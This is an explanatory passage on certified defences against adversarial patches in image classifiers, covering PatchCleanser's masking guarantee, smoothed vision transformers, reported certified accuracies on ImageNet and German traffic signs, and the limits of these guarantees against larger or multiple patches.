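An image gets a certificate if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every possible pair of masks. If an attacker then adds a patch, one mask hides it and makes the image identical to the clean image under the same mask, so at least one first-round label is correct. If all the first-round labels agree, they are all correct. If a wrong label is in the minority, the second round rejects it, because one of the added masks hides the patch and produces the correct label. If the correct label from the hiding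 mask is in the minority, it survives the second round, because the patch stays hidden whichever mask is added. The argument doesn't depend on the patch's pixels, so it holds for Patch-Fool, Attention-Fool and any future method.

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser reached 83.9% accuracy on clean images and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the image. Such a patch is about 32 pixels wide and has four times the area of a grid patch.

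PatchCleanser's guarantee covers about 74% of the images it classifies correctly. DIFFender, which repaints patches, scored higher with ViT-B/16, at 85% to 88% of correctly classified images under adaptive attacks with larger patches. A stronger attack could lower DIFFender's scores, but no patch within the assumed size can reduce PatchCleanser's accuracy below the certified level.

Such defences usually use vision transformers as their base models. *MRCert* (2026) does, and notes that many of the best certified patch defences do too, including the masking method PatchCURE and the voting method CrossCert. Although adversarial patches easily fool transformers, a classifier receives none of the attacker's pixels when a mask covers the patch, and only has to recognise an object with a piece missing. Gu and colleagues found that transformers cope better than convolutional networks with natural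 damage to a patch.

Smoothed vision transformers classify one narrow vertical band of the image at a time, drop the tokens for everything outside it, and take a vote over all the bands. If the bands are b pixels wide and the adversarial patch is m pixels wide, the patch can touch at most m + b − 1 of them. With b = 19 and m = 32, that is 50 of the 224 bands in a standard image. Each corrupted band can move one vote from the correct label to another, which cuts the lead by two, so the patch cannot overturn a lead of more than 100 votes.

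Guarantees of this kind weaken quickly as patches grow. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) used a vision transformer in PatchGuard, an earlier certified defence, and measured how many labels it had to list to guarantee including the true one. For a patch 32 pixels wide, the median image needed one label. At 80 pixels, about 13% of the image, it needed all 1,000 ImageNet labels, so the guarantee ruled none out. Without PatchGuard's masking step, this happened at 48 pixels.

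The classifier also has to classify masked images correctly. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With ordinary training, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of images for a wide convolutional network and 4.8% for ResNet-50, because the networks misclassified masked signs. Training on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, but lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 points.

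Checking each certificate took 666 runs of the classifier, which matches 36 single masks plus their 630 pairs. The study therefore tested 2,000 of the 12,630 images, and it trained each model only once. The retrained defence kept 80.9% and 85.7% accuracy against adversarial patches computed for the undefended networks. These figures are well above the certified ones because a certificate must hold for the worst possible patch.

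The guarantee also holds only if the attacker stays within the assumed size and number of patches. If the masks are designed for one patch, an attacker can place two small patches on opposite sides of an image so that no single mask covers both. Patch-Fool can alter several grid patches at once. Covering such attacks would require masks for every combination of positions, which would multiply the number of runs and hide more of the object.
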